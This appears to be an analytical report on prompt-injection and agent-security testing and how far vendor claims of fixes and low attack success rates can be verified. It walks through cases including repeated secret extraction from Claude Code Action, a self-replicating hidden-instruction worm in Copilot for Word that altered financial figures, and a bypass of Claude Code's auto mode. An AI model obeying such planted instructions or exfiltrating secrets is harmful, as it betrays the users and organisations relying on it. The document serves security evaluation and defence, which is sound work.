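The paper's evidence on whether agents have improved since 2025 is weaker still. The team studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw has many layers of defense, but it is a different product, so the comparison can't show whether the two tested companies fixed theirs. The authors also warn that an attacker could "theoretically" get OpenClaw to rewrite its own code and turn off its protections. They may well be right, but they inferred this from OpenClaw's design, which is weaker evidence than the commands they ran in the other two tests.

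### CodeWall's claims about McKinsey

Testers, like vendors, can overstate their results. In March 2026 the security startup CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its own staff. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that the agent gained full read and write access to the main database within two hours. It lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of computing.

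McKinsey confirmed the flaw. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the company fixed it within hours and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed client data.

The technology analyst Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but the claims about its scope unproven. His main complaint is that CodeWall mixes up data an attacker could have reached, data the agent opened, and data it copied out. The figure of 46.5 million could be the number of messages the agent retrieved or just a count of rows in a table. CodeWall published no screenshots, file fingerprints or records of the attack that would settle this.

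News reports made the confusion worse. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, which relays a Financial Times report, states that hackers "accessed millions of internal messages". But CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their extent.

Both companies' statements may be true. CodeWall says its agent retrieved real data, including an employee's identifier, and an employee's identifier isn't client data. But consultants discuss client work in Lilli. If the agent opened even a few of those conversations, then either McKinsey's investigators missed it or the company's statement uses "client data" in a narrow sense. CodeWall could have settled the question by showing a neutral third party a list of the records the agent retrieved.

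CodeWall and McKinsey each have an interest in their own version. CodeWall's post ends by inviting companies to try its automated testing, which a break-in at a famous firm helps advertise, and McKinsey needs to reassure its clients. Price says McKinsey's staff proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, they had a chance to object to the figures, which slightly supports CodeWall's version, although readers don't know what McKinsey changed. Kiledjian had no access to the forensic findings, so he can judge the quality of CodeWall's evidence but not what happened in the database.

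The case also shows that an attack reported as "hacking an AI" may have little to do with AI. The agent got in through a well-known kind of database flaw and parts of the web service that didn't require a login. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that these were classic failures of application security. He did see one new danger. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have changed the advice the platform gave to consultants. CodeWall describes what such an attacker could have done but doesn't claim to have done it.

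Days later CodeWall reported another break-in, at the recruiting company Jack & Jill. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* points out that all the details came from CodeWall and nobody had independently verified them. To its credit, CodeWall also reported that its agent failed, over 28 rounds of conversation, to get the company's voice assistant to break its rules.

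### Three claims about a fix

After a vendor confirms a flaw, it usually announces that the flaw is fixed. "Fixed" can mean three different things, and how well an outsider can check the claim depends on which one the vendor means.

| Claim | What an outsider can do |
| --- | --- |
| This attack no longer works | Repeat the attack |
| This kind of attack no longer works | Disprove the claim by finding a variant that works |
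| The cause is gone | Disprove it in the same way; confirming it takes access to the code or design |

Checking whether an attack still works is cheap if it used to work often. An attack with an 80% success rate has less than a 1% chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures are good evidence that something has changed. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 an attempt, they cost $6. An attack that worked one time in ten has about a 5% chance of failing 29 times in a row, so 29 failures cost $58 and are still weaker evidence than those three.

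Three failures don't show that the attack has stopped working, however. If the vendor has only cut the success rate from 80% to 5%, the tester will still see three failures in a row 86% of the time. She would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attack that works 5% of the time is still dangerous when it is sent to thousands of people, so a tester who writes "fixed" after three tries may be giving those people bad advice.

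The attack may also fail even though the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw, for example because a filter blocks the tester's exact wording or her server's address. She can check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the name on the email or the account she uses. If the attack then works again, the vendor has blocked her example without fixing the flaw.

Researchers who recovered the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported the problem to all three companies and were later "unable to launch the same attacks", as Willison quotes their paper. They claim only that the attacks they had already tried no longer work, while Willison concludes that the problem looks fixed. The researchers had traced the weakness to encryption keys that related models shared, and the failed attacks don't show whether the companies changed the keys or blocked those particular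 requests.

An outsider can conclude more when the vendor removes a capability altogether. After Ayush Paul extracted users' details through links on his website, Anthropic stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched. Anyone with an account can use harmless pages to test whether Claude still follows such links. If it never does, every attack that needs those links should fail, whatever its wording. The test therefore comes close to checking for that whole kind of attack, but it doesn't cover other ways of getting data out of the product.

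### Patch after patch at Anthropic

Elad Meged's work shows how a vendor can fix every reported attack without getting rid of the problem. In 2026, on Anthropic's own repository, he attacked Claude Code Action, an agent that responds automatically to repository events. Several times, Anthropic patched the hole he had used to extract secrets and paid him, and he then found another way in.

Meged told Help Net Security that the patches helped him. Each one changed what the harness counted as safe, which showed him where to look next. By the final round, he was recovering secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. It required no connection to an attacker's server and left nothing in the logs. A vendor's statement that it has found no evidence of misuse is therefore limited reassurance, because an attack of this kind would leave very little to find.

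Anthropic's patches stopped the attacks Meged had reported, but not that kind of attack, since he kept producing new ones with the same effect. Meged thinks this is because the harness classifies something as safe too early, and later stages rely on that classification without checking it again. He found the same pattern in Google's and OpenAI's coding agents, which suggests a shared design error rather than carelessness at one company.

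Meged argues that paying for each bug can hide a design flaw. A vendor can pay generously round after round and still treat each finding as a separate problem. Each payment then makes the matter look closed, although the same weakness keeps turning up in new places. He contrasts this with Google, which titled its own fix "Update to the Trust Model" and so told customers that the design had been at fault.

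He is right that a list of closed reports is weak evidence about the underlying design. But the payments don't seem to be the problem. Without them, Meged might have stopped after the first round, and Anthropic would have known less. A vendor could keep paying per bug and also state in its notices when several fixes address the same weakness. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), Anthropic also released several patches and assigned the problem a number in the public catalog of software flaws, so customers can at least look it up.

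The patches may have helped even though Meged kept bypassing them. If each round took him much longer than the one before, they were slowing attackers down, which is most of what security measures achieve. They were achieving very little if every round took the same few days. He says the attacks became harder to detect, but that doesn't mean they became harder to find. Reports like his would be more useful if they included the hours spent on each round.

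Another researcher, RyotaK, says he has reported around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. This is his own count, and some of the 50 may be closely related, but it lends some support to Meged's picture of a boundary that Anthropic has to keep redrawing.

Meged says that Anthropic treated him well, that its fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy, and that the pipeline runs dozens of checks. This praise makes his criticism more credible, because he doesn't appear to have a grievance. He does have a commercial interest in concluding that patches aren't enough, since he builds AI agents for penetration testing at Novee. The extracted secrets show that the attack worked, whatever his motives. His explanation of the cause is more open to dispute, but he presented the code behind it at the Black Hat security conference in August, where other specialists could examine it.

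Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, stresses that Meged attacked default configurations. Many other organizations run these agents with the same defaults. All three vendors have released mitigations, but when a vendor fixes its own repository, the settings in its customers' repositories don't change, so customers still have to check their own.

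### Copilot for Word after 144 days

Måløy demonstrated an attack on Copilot for Word in which a document with hidden instructions got Copilot to halve the financial figures in a report that a user was drafting. Copilot also copied the instructions into the report, so when someone later used that report as a source, the same thing happened again, even after the original document was gone. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) writes that he had often seen hidden text in documents, but never text designed to reproduce itself.

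Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on March 6, 2026. In early April the company released a new editing feature, and his original wording stopped working, but the attack worked again after he changed the wording. Microsoft opened a second case one day after he reported this. On July 14 it moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, as a second fix. By the next day Måløy had succeeded again, using the even newer GPT-5.6. He published on July 28, 144 days after his first report instead of the usual 90.

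The April episode shows that a fix can stop a specific attack without stopping others of the same kind. If Måløy had only retried his first document, he would have correctly reported that the attack no longer worked. A small change showed that the same kind of attack was still possible. The July episode also provides some evidence about where the fault lies. The attack still worked after a change of model, so anyone who hopes the next model will solve the problem should want it tested first.

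Måløy says the flaw persists because of how language models work. A model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced the model's output. A separate detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects, and would face the same difficulty. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) also calls the weakness architectural, and reports that no comparable product has a complete defense against this kind of attack. Malwarebytes sells security software, and the article explains how its product can turn Copilot off, but researchers who have no product to sell make the same argument about prompt injection in general.

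This explanation fits what Måløy observed, but his experiments don't prove it. The two failed fixes show that Microsoft hadn't solved the problem by the end of July, but not that it is unsolvable, and Måløy didn't see how Microsoft had built either fix. Microsoft also had fewer options than Anthropic had with Paul's attack. Claude remains useful without following links on fetched pages, whereas drafting from other documents is a large part of Copilot for Word's purpose.

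Måløy speaks well of Microsoft, which worked with him throughout and fixed other flaws he found. One of them let a web page plant a lasting false memory in Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer without any action on their part. The fix for his Outlook attacks depends on a setting that marks email from outside the organization. Those attacks may fail when a researcher retests them with the setting on, even though companies that have left it off are still exposed.

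## What a low attack success rate proves

Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code's auto mode for Anthropic, and all 720 prompt-injection attempts on each model failed. These failures put an upper limit on how often such attacks succeed, without proving that they never do. The limit takes one line of algebra to calculate, but it is harder to decide what counts as an attempt and which attacks the limit covers.

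### Per attempt and after k attempts

The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate after *k* attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The same test can give very different values for the two rates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model, describes a test of the model operating a computer through its graphical interface. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before acting) and Anthropic's additional safeguards off, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes came in one scenario, so the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded was 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

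The per-attempt rate is the better guide to what happens when an agent comes across one planted instruction, while the rate after 200 attempts better shows what a persistent attacker can achieve. Anthropic published both here, but headlines usually include only one.

Testers also have to decide which attempts to count. Suppose a tester plants 100 instructions on web pages, and the agent reads 40 of them and obeys four. The success rate is 4% if she counts every instruction she planted, or 10% if she counts only those the agent read. When Anthropic tested its browser agent with Opus 4.5, it counted only the attacks that the model encountered, which gives the higher figure. For Opus 5, it chose test pages on which the agent always sees the attack, so the two figures are the same.

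A lower attack success rate can also come from changes in the grading or the kinds of attack included, with no change in the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts 63% of the time. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic gave 16.5% for Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, also after 100 attempts. By then, Anthropic had stopped including attacks in which the user is the attacker and had worked with Gray Swan to correct grading errors.

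Anthropic publishes more of this detail than its competitors. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic was the only one of the three large American developers in early 2026 to give attack success rates by surface and by number of attempts. OpenAI published benchmark scores, and Google described improvements over its own earlier models. VentureBeat later pointed out that OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score against known attacks on a single surface. A buyer who picks the vendor with the least alarming numbers may be picking the one that discloses least.

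### The limit that zero successes set

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

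| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a tester needs 299 attempts that all fail. If one attempt succeeds, the tester needs 473 attempts in total to support the same claim, so anyone who expects an occasional success should plan for the larger number.

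The limit means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a tester would get 300 failures in a row at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 1%. A product that meets the claim by a small margin will also usually fail the test. If attacks on it succeed 0.5% of the time, for example, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a success.

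Even if the attack success rate is at most 0.42%, an attacker who reaches 10,000 agents could hijack 42 of them. To support a limit of 0.01%, a tester would need 30,000 attempts with no successful attacks, which would cost $60,000 at the lower illustrative price.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that the tester's attacks are a fair sample of those the product will face.

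### Attempts at the same scenario

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the next. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally hard, the attack success rate after *k* attempts should be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate for a single attempt. Published results fall below this, often by a lot.

| Test, without added safeguards for Claude | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Rate if independent | Measured rate |
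| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost exactly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The fourth row is the clearest case. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, a scenario would have almost no chance of surviving 200 attempts. But 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and the later version of this test has 14 scenarios, so three apparently survived. The attacker also revised its attacks as it went, which should have made later attempts more successful.

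This is probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty, with the attack succeeding often in some and rarely or never in others. The variation helps the defender, because 200 attempts are less likely to produce a success than the per-attempt rate suggests. But it also weakens the evidence from a clean test result. Ten failed attempts in a scenario where the model always resists provide little more evidence than one, so a tester's 720 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

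Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Testers can roughly correct for it by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. The result equals the total number of attempts if *ρ* is 0 and the number of scenarios if *ρ* is 1.

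### Attacks the tester didn't think of

Testers can't draw a random sample of the attacks that criminals will use next year, as a pollster can from a list of voters, because no list of those attacks exists. Attackers also don't choose at random. They look for whatever works and reuse it, so an attack that makes up a tiny share of all conceivable attacks can make up most of the real ones.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show how much the measured success rate can depend on the attacker. Its older automated attacker never succeeded against the model on a graphical interface with extended thinking on, even with 200 attempts per scenario. If that test also had 14 scenarios, the formula would put the success rate below about 0.1%. Anthropic then got a stronger attacker from Gray Swan, and 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against the same model, so the earlier result was accurate only for the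 weaker attacker.

An adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks after seeing how the model responds, is a stronger tool than a fixed attack set. Anthropic warns in both system cards that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defenses, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

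Some tests fall in between. For the coding scenarios in the Opus 5 card, Gray Swan's attacker practiced on earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it against Opus 5. Anthropic lists this as an adaptive test, but if the attacker never practiced on Opus 5, its 0.56% success rate per attempt is probably lower than that of an attacker trained directly against the model.

Withholding some test cases from the vendor lets a tester check whether a fix works on attacks the vendor hasn't seen. Apollo Research gave Anthropic some of its successful attacks on auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic used them to improve it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. But Apollo wrote both sets,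 so the test can't show how the classifier would handle kinds of attacks that Apollo hadn't thought of.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger. The attacker can practice on the exact test scenarios and make many attempts, whereas a real attacker doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with every try. This argument is only partly convincing, because anyone can buy Claude Code for $20 a month and practice on their own copy without the victim noticing, although Anthropic might. The attacker still has to guess what the victim will ask the agent to do and which files it can reach, so a real attack should succeed less often than one tuned to a known scenario.

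### The 720 attempts against auto mode

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of data or passwords. The firm tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ran them against Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code 2.1.205, without the safeguards in Anthropic's own browser extension.

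The upper limit on a model's attack success rate is 0.42% if all 720 attempts were independent, but 4.1% if only the 72 scenarios were.

The higher figure can also be interpreted without knowing how the repeated attempts relate to each other. All ten attempts failed in each of the 72 scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, an attack would succeed within ten attempts in at most 4.1% of similar scenarios.

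| Correlation between attempts in a scenario (*ρ*) | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Anthropic's other tests give some idea of which row to use. The 15 successes against Opus 5 on a graphical interface imply a correlation of about 0.07. In a browser test of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes came from 81 of the 129 scenarios. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for repeated trials, fits those figures with a correlation of about 0.5. These correlations suggest a limit between 0.7% and 2.3%, but this is only a rough guide because neither test used Trajectory Labs' scenarios.

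Trajectory Labs could have avoided the problem by running 720 different scenarios once each. That would have supported the 0.42% limit without any assumption about repeated attempts, but it would have taken much more work, since writing a scenario takes far longer than repeating one. Repetition also helps find attacks that succeed only occasionally. If an attack works one time in twenty in a given scenario, a single try will usually miss it, but ten tries have a 40% chance of exposing it.

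The attacks succeeded 137 times in 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's "Full Access" setting, so Anthropic's models resisted attacks that worked on a leading competitor. But Trajectory Labs didn't adapt the attacks to the models it was testing. The result is therefore evidence of how these models handle attacks that worked on an earlier Claude, and much weaker evidence of how they would handle an attacker who studies auto mode itself.

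The zero is also weak evidence that auto mode helps, because so few attacks succeeded without it. If the 0.09% average with permission checks bypassed covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, another 2,160 attempts would have a 14% chance of producing no successes even if auto mode blocked nothing.

Anthropic's browser test can measure auto mode's effect, because many more attacks succeeded without it. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 web scenarios, and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, faced ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode on, they succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8 and in none against Opus 5. This is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks of the kind these testers write.

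The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* claims more in its headline than the test results support. The article explains that attacks failed in all 129 scenarios only when auto mode was on. That result is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and the rate could be higher if attackers try different ones.

### Rehberger's 15 runs

Willison wrote on August 8, the day after Anthropic's announcement, that he would like to see more independent confirmation. He described a type of attack, through a malicious software package, that he thought no version of auto mode could stop.

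On August 26, Rehberger reported that an attack not in Trajectory Labs' set got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run his code in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs.

He called this a small sample. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs, and about 28% to 99% for four in five. Five runs are too few to distinguish an attack that works one time in three from one that works nine times in ten. But even the lowest of these values is well above 4.1%, the most cautious limit for the Trajectory Labs test. If Rehberger's attack succeeded only 4.1% of the time, he would get three or more successes in about one in 1,500 sets of five runs.

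Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between 0% and 60 to 80%. Both results can be true because they describe different attacks. Trajectory Labs measured the average success of 72 attack scenarios it had prepared in advance. Rehberger searched for one attack that worked against this particular product, then reported how often it succeeded. As Willison's correspondent noted, Rehberger's attack isn't a prompt injection in the narrow sense, so even a set of thousands of prompt injections might not include anything like it.

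A user's risk depends on the mix of attacks she meets. Suppose one attack in 100 is like Rehberger's and that such attacks succeed two-thirds of the time, as his did over the 15 runs combined. Even if every other attack fails, the overall success rate is 0.67%, which is above the 0.42% limit. Nobody knows the real share of such attacks, but publishing an attack that works tends to increase it.

According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature and not a security guarantee. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the behavior is working as designed. The reply is consistent with the small print of the August announcement, in which Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

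Rehberger's attack is harder to reconcile with how Anthropic's staff talked about the result. According to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that layered defenses could reduce prompt injection on unseen attacks to approximately zero. "Unseen" can mean examples Anthropic hadn't been given, like Trajectory Labs' attacks, or a different approach, like Rehberger's. The 720 failures support Cherny's statement for new examples of familiar attacks, but they could not support it for new approaches.

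If auto mode isn't a security guarantee, customers shouldn't treat a 0.00% attack success rate as one. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring what it does. That advice would still apply if his 80% figure turned out to be 30%.

### Six thousand emails

An amateur experiment produced a larger number of failed attacks. Fernando Irarrázaval connected OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to an email address and invited the public to make it leak a secret. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, that they cost $500 in computing, and that the volume of incoming mail got Irarrázaval's Google account suspended.

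The formula gives an upper limit of 0.05% if the 6,000 emails were independent. They probably weren't, since people tend to send variations on one idea. Counting each of the 2,000 participants once raises the limit to 0.15%. Both limits are below 0.42%, the lowest that Trajectory Labs' test can support for any one model.

These low limits apply only to emails like the ones people sent, and to an assistant set up like this one. Irarrázaval had given it written rules never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email, and many users won't write such rules. The assistant was also very suspicious. When someone sent it a screenshot and congratulated it on its Hacker News ranking, it warned that this might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An assistant that treated a customer's ordinary mail this way would be hard to work with.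 Since an agent that ignores all email can't leak anything by email, a tester should also check that the agent still does its job.

Irarrázaval (2026) acknowledges in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that he didn't test a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant, which he thinks is more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. He also suspects that the choice of model explains the result, and would like to repeat the challenge with weaker models.

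The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, though. In Anthropic's tests on a graphical interface, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of single attempts. In coding scenarios, the attacker Anthropic used failed every time, even with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate against the same model was zero in two settings and high in the third, depending on the attacker and the attack surface. Six thousand emails from members of the public, some presumably just curious, are a weaker test than a few hundred attempts by a program built to attack the model.

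The experiment matches Willison's impression that the companies' training has made these attacks much harder to carry out. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker.

### What fixed sets are good for

A fixed set of attacks is better for comparing two products, though it can't show how a product will fare against an attacker who adapts. If every model faces the same attacks, a difference in their scores comes from the models or their settings. An adaptive attacker produces different attacks for each model, so a low score may mean only that the attacks on that model were weak.

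The newer Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card works this way. Gray Swan built it with the UK and US government institutes and several developers. Participants in a competition attacked frontier models in 28 scenarios, and the organizers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on more than one model. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
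| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Opus 5 did better than its predecessor, while GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5. A single attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) takes these figures as real progress. He says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Results on a fixed test set can be good evidence of that improvement, but even perfect results would not show that general prevention is possible.

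The comparison is fair only if the attackers didn't develop their attacks by practicing on one of the models being compared. Anthropic says the score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable because participants had attacked that model in the competition. Anthropic's coding test raises the same concern. Its success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, but if the attacker had practiced on Opus 4.8, part of that drop reflects attacks tailored to the older model. In the Trajectory Labs test, the bias should instead favor GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were made for a Claude model, so they were, if anything, more likely to work on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, unless Anthropic had since trained its models against similar attacks.

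Repeated attempts also complicate comparisons. In Codex's "Auto-review" mode, 42 of the 720 attempts succeeded, compared with none against Claude Code. Each scenario was attempted ten times, so those 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios. If the two products were equally strong, and attacks in five scenarios succeeded against only one of them, the chance that it would be Codex every time is 1 in 32. That is decent evidence that Claude Code resisted these attacks better, but much weaker than 42 to 0 suggests. The comparison with Codex's safeguards off is firmer, since 137 successes must have come from at least 14 scenarios.

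Fixed test sets also become less informative over time. Anthropic stopped reporting Gray Swan's older benchmark because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, which left too little difference to measure. Scores on the replacement will presumably approach the maximum too.

A ranking on one set of tests doesn't necessarily carry over to another, even among models from a single vendor. Mythos 5 came a close second to Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, well ahead of Sonnet 5. In the browser scenarios without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5, and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. A company that chose Mythos 5 over Sonnet 5 for a browser agent because of its benchmark score would have picked the model with about 30 times the attack success rate, and would have had to rely on auto mode to stop those attacks.

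## Which vendor claims can be checked, and with what access

A customer with a $20 subscription can test whether a particular attack works on her copy of Claude Code, but she can't check whether other customers come to less harm in auto mode, because only Anthropic has the necessary records. Most published vendor claims about agent security fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Levels of access

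Brundage and colleagues define three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees the outputs, as a paying customer does. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning, samples of internal logs, or logits (the raw scores the model computes for each possible next piece of text). White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and training data.

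These definitions were written for models, but a tester might also want to see other parts of an agent product. For auto mode, it would be most useful to see the classifier's decision on any action the tester chooses and a list of the filters running on the day of the test, neither of which requires access to the model's weights.

White-box access to a model can't replace access to the vendor's documents and staff. For that kind of access, Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, records of decisions, user complaints, and interviews with the people who run a process. A researcher with all of Claude's weights still couldn't tell how often Claude Code deletes customers' files, or whether anyone at Anthropic reads the alerts from its monitors.

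The table gives the least access that can check five common kinds of claim.

| Claim | Least access needed | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named attack fails | Black-box: a subscription | A variant may still work |
| A published attack success rate is reproducible | Black-box, plus the test set, product version and settings | The vendor may have changed its filters since |
| A filter blocks a stated share of dangerous actions | Black-box if the product shows the filter's decisions, otherwise gray-box | The share depends on which actions the tester chooses |
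| Real users suffer less harm | Usage logs, and the rules for selecting and grading sessions | People who choose different settings may do different work |
| The vendor monitors its own agents | Internal code, documents and staff | Monitoring may miss what it covers |

An outsider can begin to check a vendor's claims about attacks and filters by running the product, but no test she can run would reveal harm to other users or monitoring inside the company.

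### What gets in the way of repeating a test

Vendors update their products faster than researchers can test them. Trajectory Labs ran its 720 attempts per model on Claude Code 2.1.205 in July 2026, and by October researchers were testing version 2.1.288. Installing the old version doesn't always help, because it may not work with newer models. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in locked-down environments, used version 2.1.206 for all its Claude models. Then Anthropic released Opus 5, which that version didn't recognize, so every request failed. The researchers tested Opus 5 on version 2.1.220 instead, because rerunning all the other models would have been costly. They disclosed the exception, but any difference in results between Opus 5 and the older models could come partly from the version change.

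Staying on the same version of Claude Code also doesn't guarantee the same filters on Anthropic's servers. Brundage and colleagues call it "configuration drift" when results go out of date because the vendor changed something around the model. They mention system prompts, filter thresholds, and rules that send requests to different models, which may vary by user or time of day. So two researchers could test different products in the same week without knowing it. A vendor could make this much easier to detect by giving its server-side configuration a version number and recording that number in the customer's logs.

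Unpublished test sets are a harder problem to fix, because secrecy keeps vendors from tuning their models to the test. Without Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, an outsider has to write her own. If five of her 720 attempts succeed, she won't know whether her scenarios were harder or the product got worse. Publishing the originals would let her run the same test, but it would ruin them for future tests. Trajectory Labs could instead share them confidentially with a second evaluator.

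Researchers also change settings, sometimes in ways that matter a lot. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares ways of approving a coding agent's actions, including auto mode. Its tests used Anthropic's official software and rules, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model. The result shows how Anthropic's rules perform when another company's model applies them, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's figures.

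The term "default settings" can be ambiguous because defaults change between versions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, but in earlier versions they did so only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Two testers with Enterprise accounts on different versions could therefore both report using the defaults but have tested different permission modes.

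In Anthropic's comparison with Codex, the GPT-5.6 Sol runs used the "max" reasoning setting and the Claude runs used "high". Anthropic discloses this difference, so someone repeating the test could try both models at several reasoning settings.

### The paid testers

Besides citing the 720 attempts, Anthropic argues for making auto mode the default because it catches dangerous commands that people approve. To test this, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, since only the text had changed.

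The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. The remaining 110 were allowed by both. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap is far too large to be luck. The testers were working on someone else's practice project and had nothing to lose, so a developer about to wipe her own database would probably look somewhat harder. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, so they probably don't study each one.

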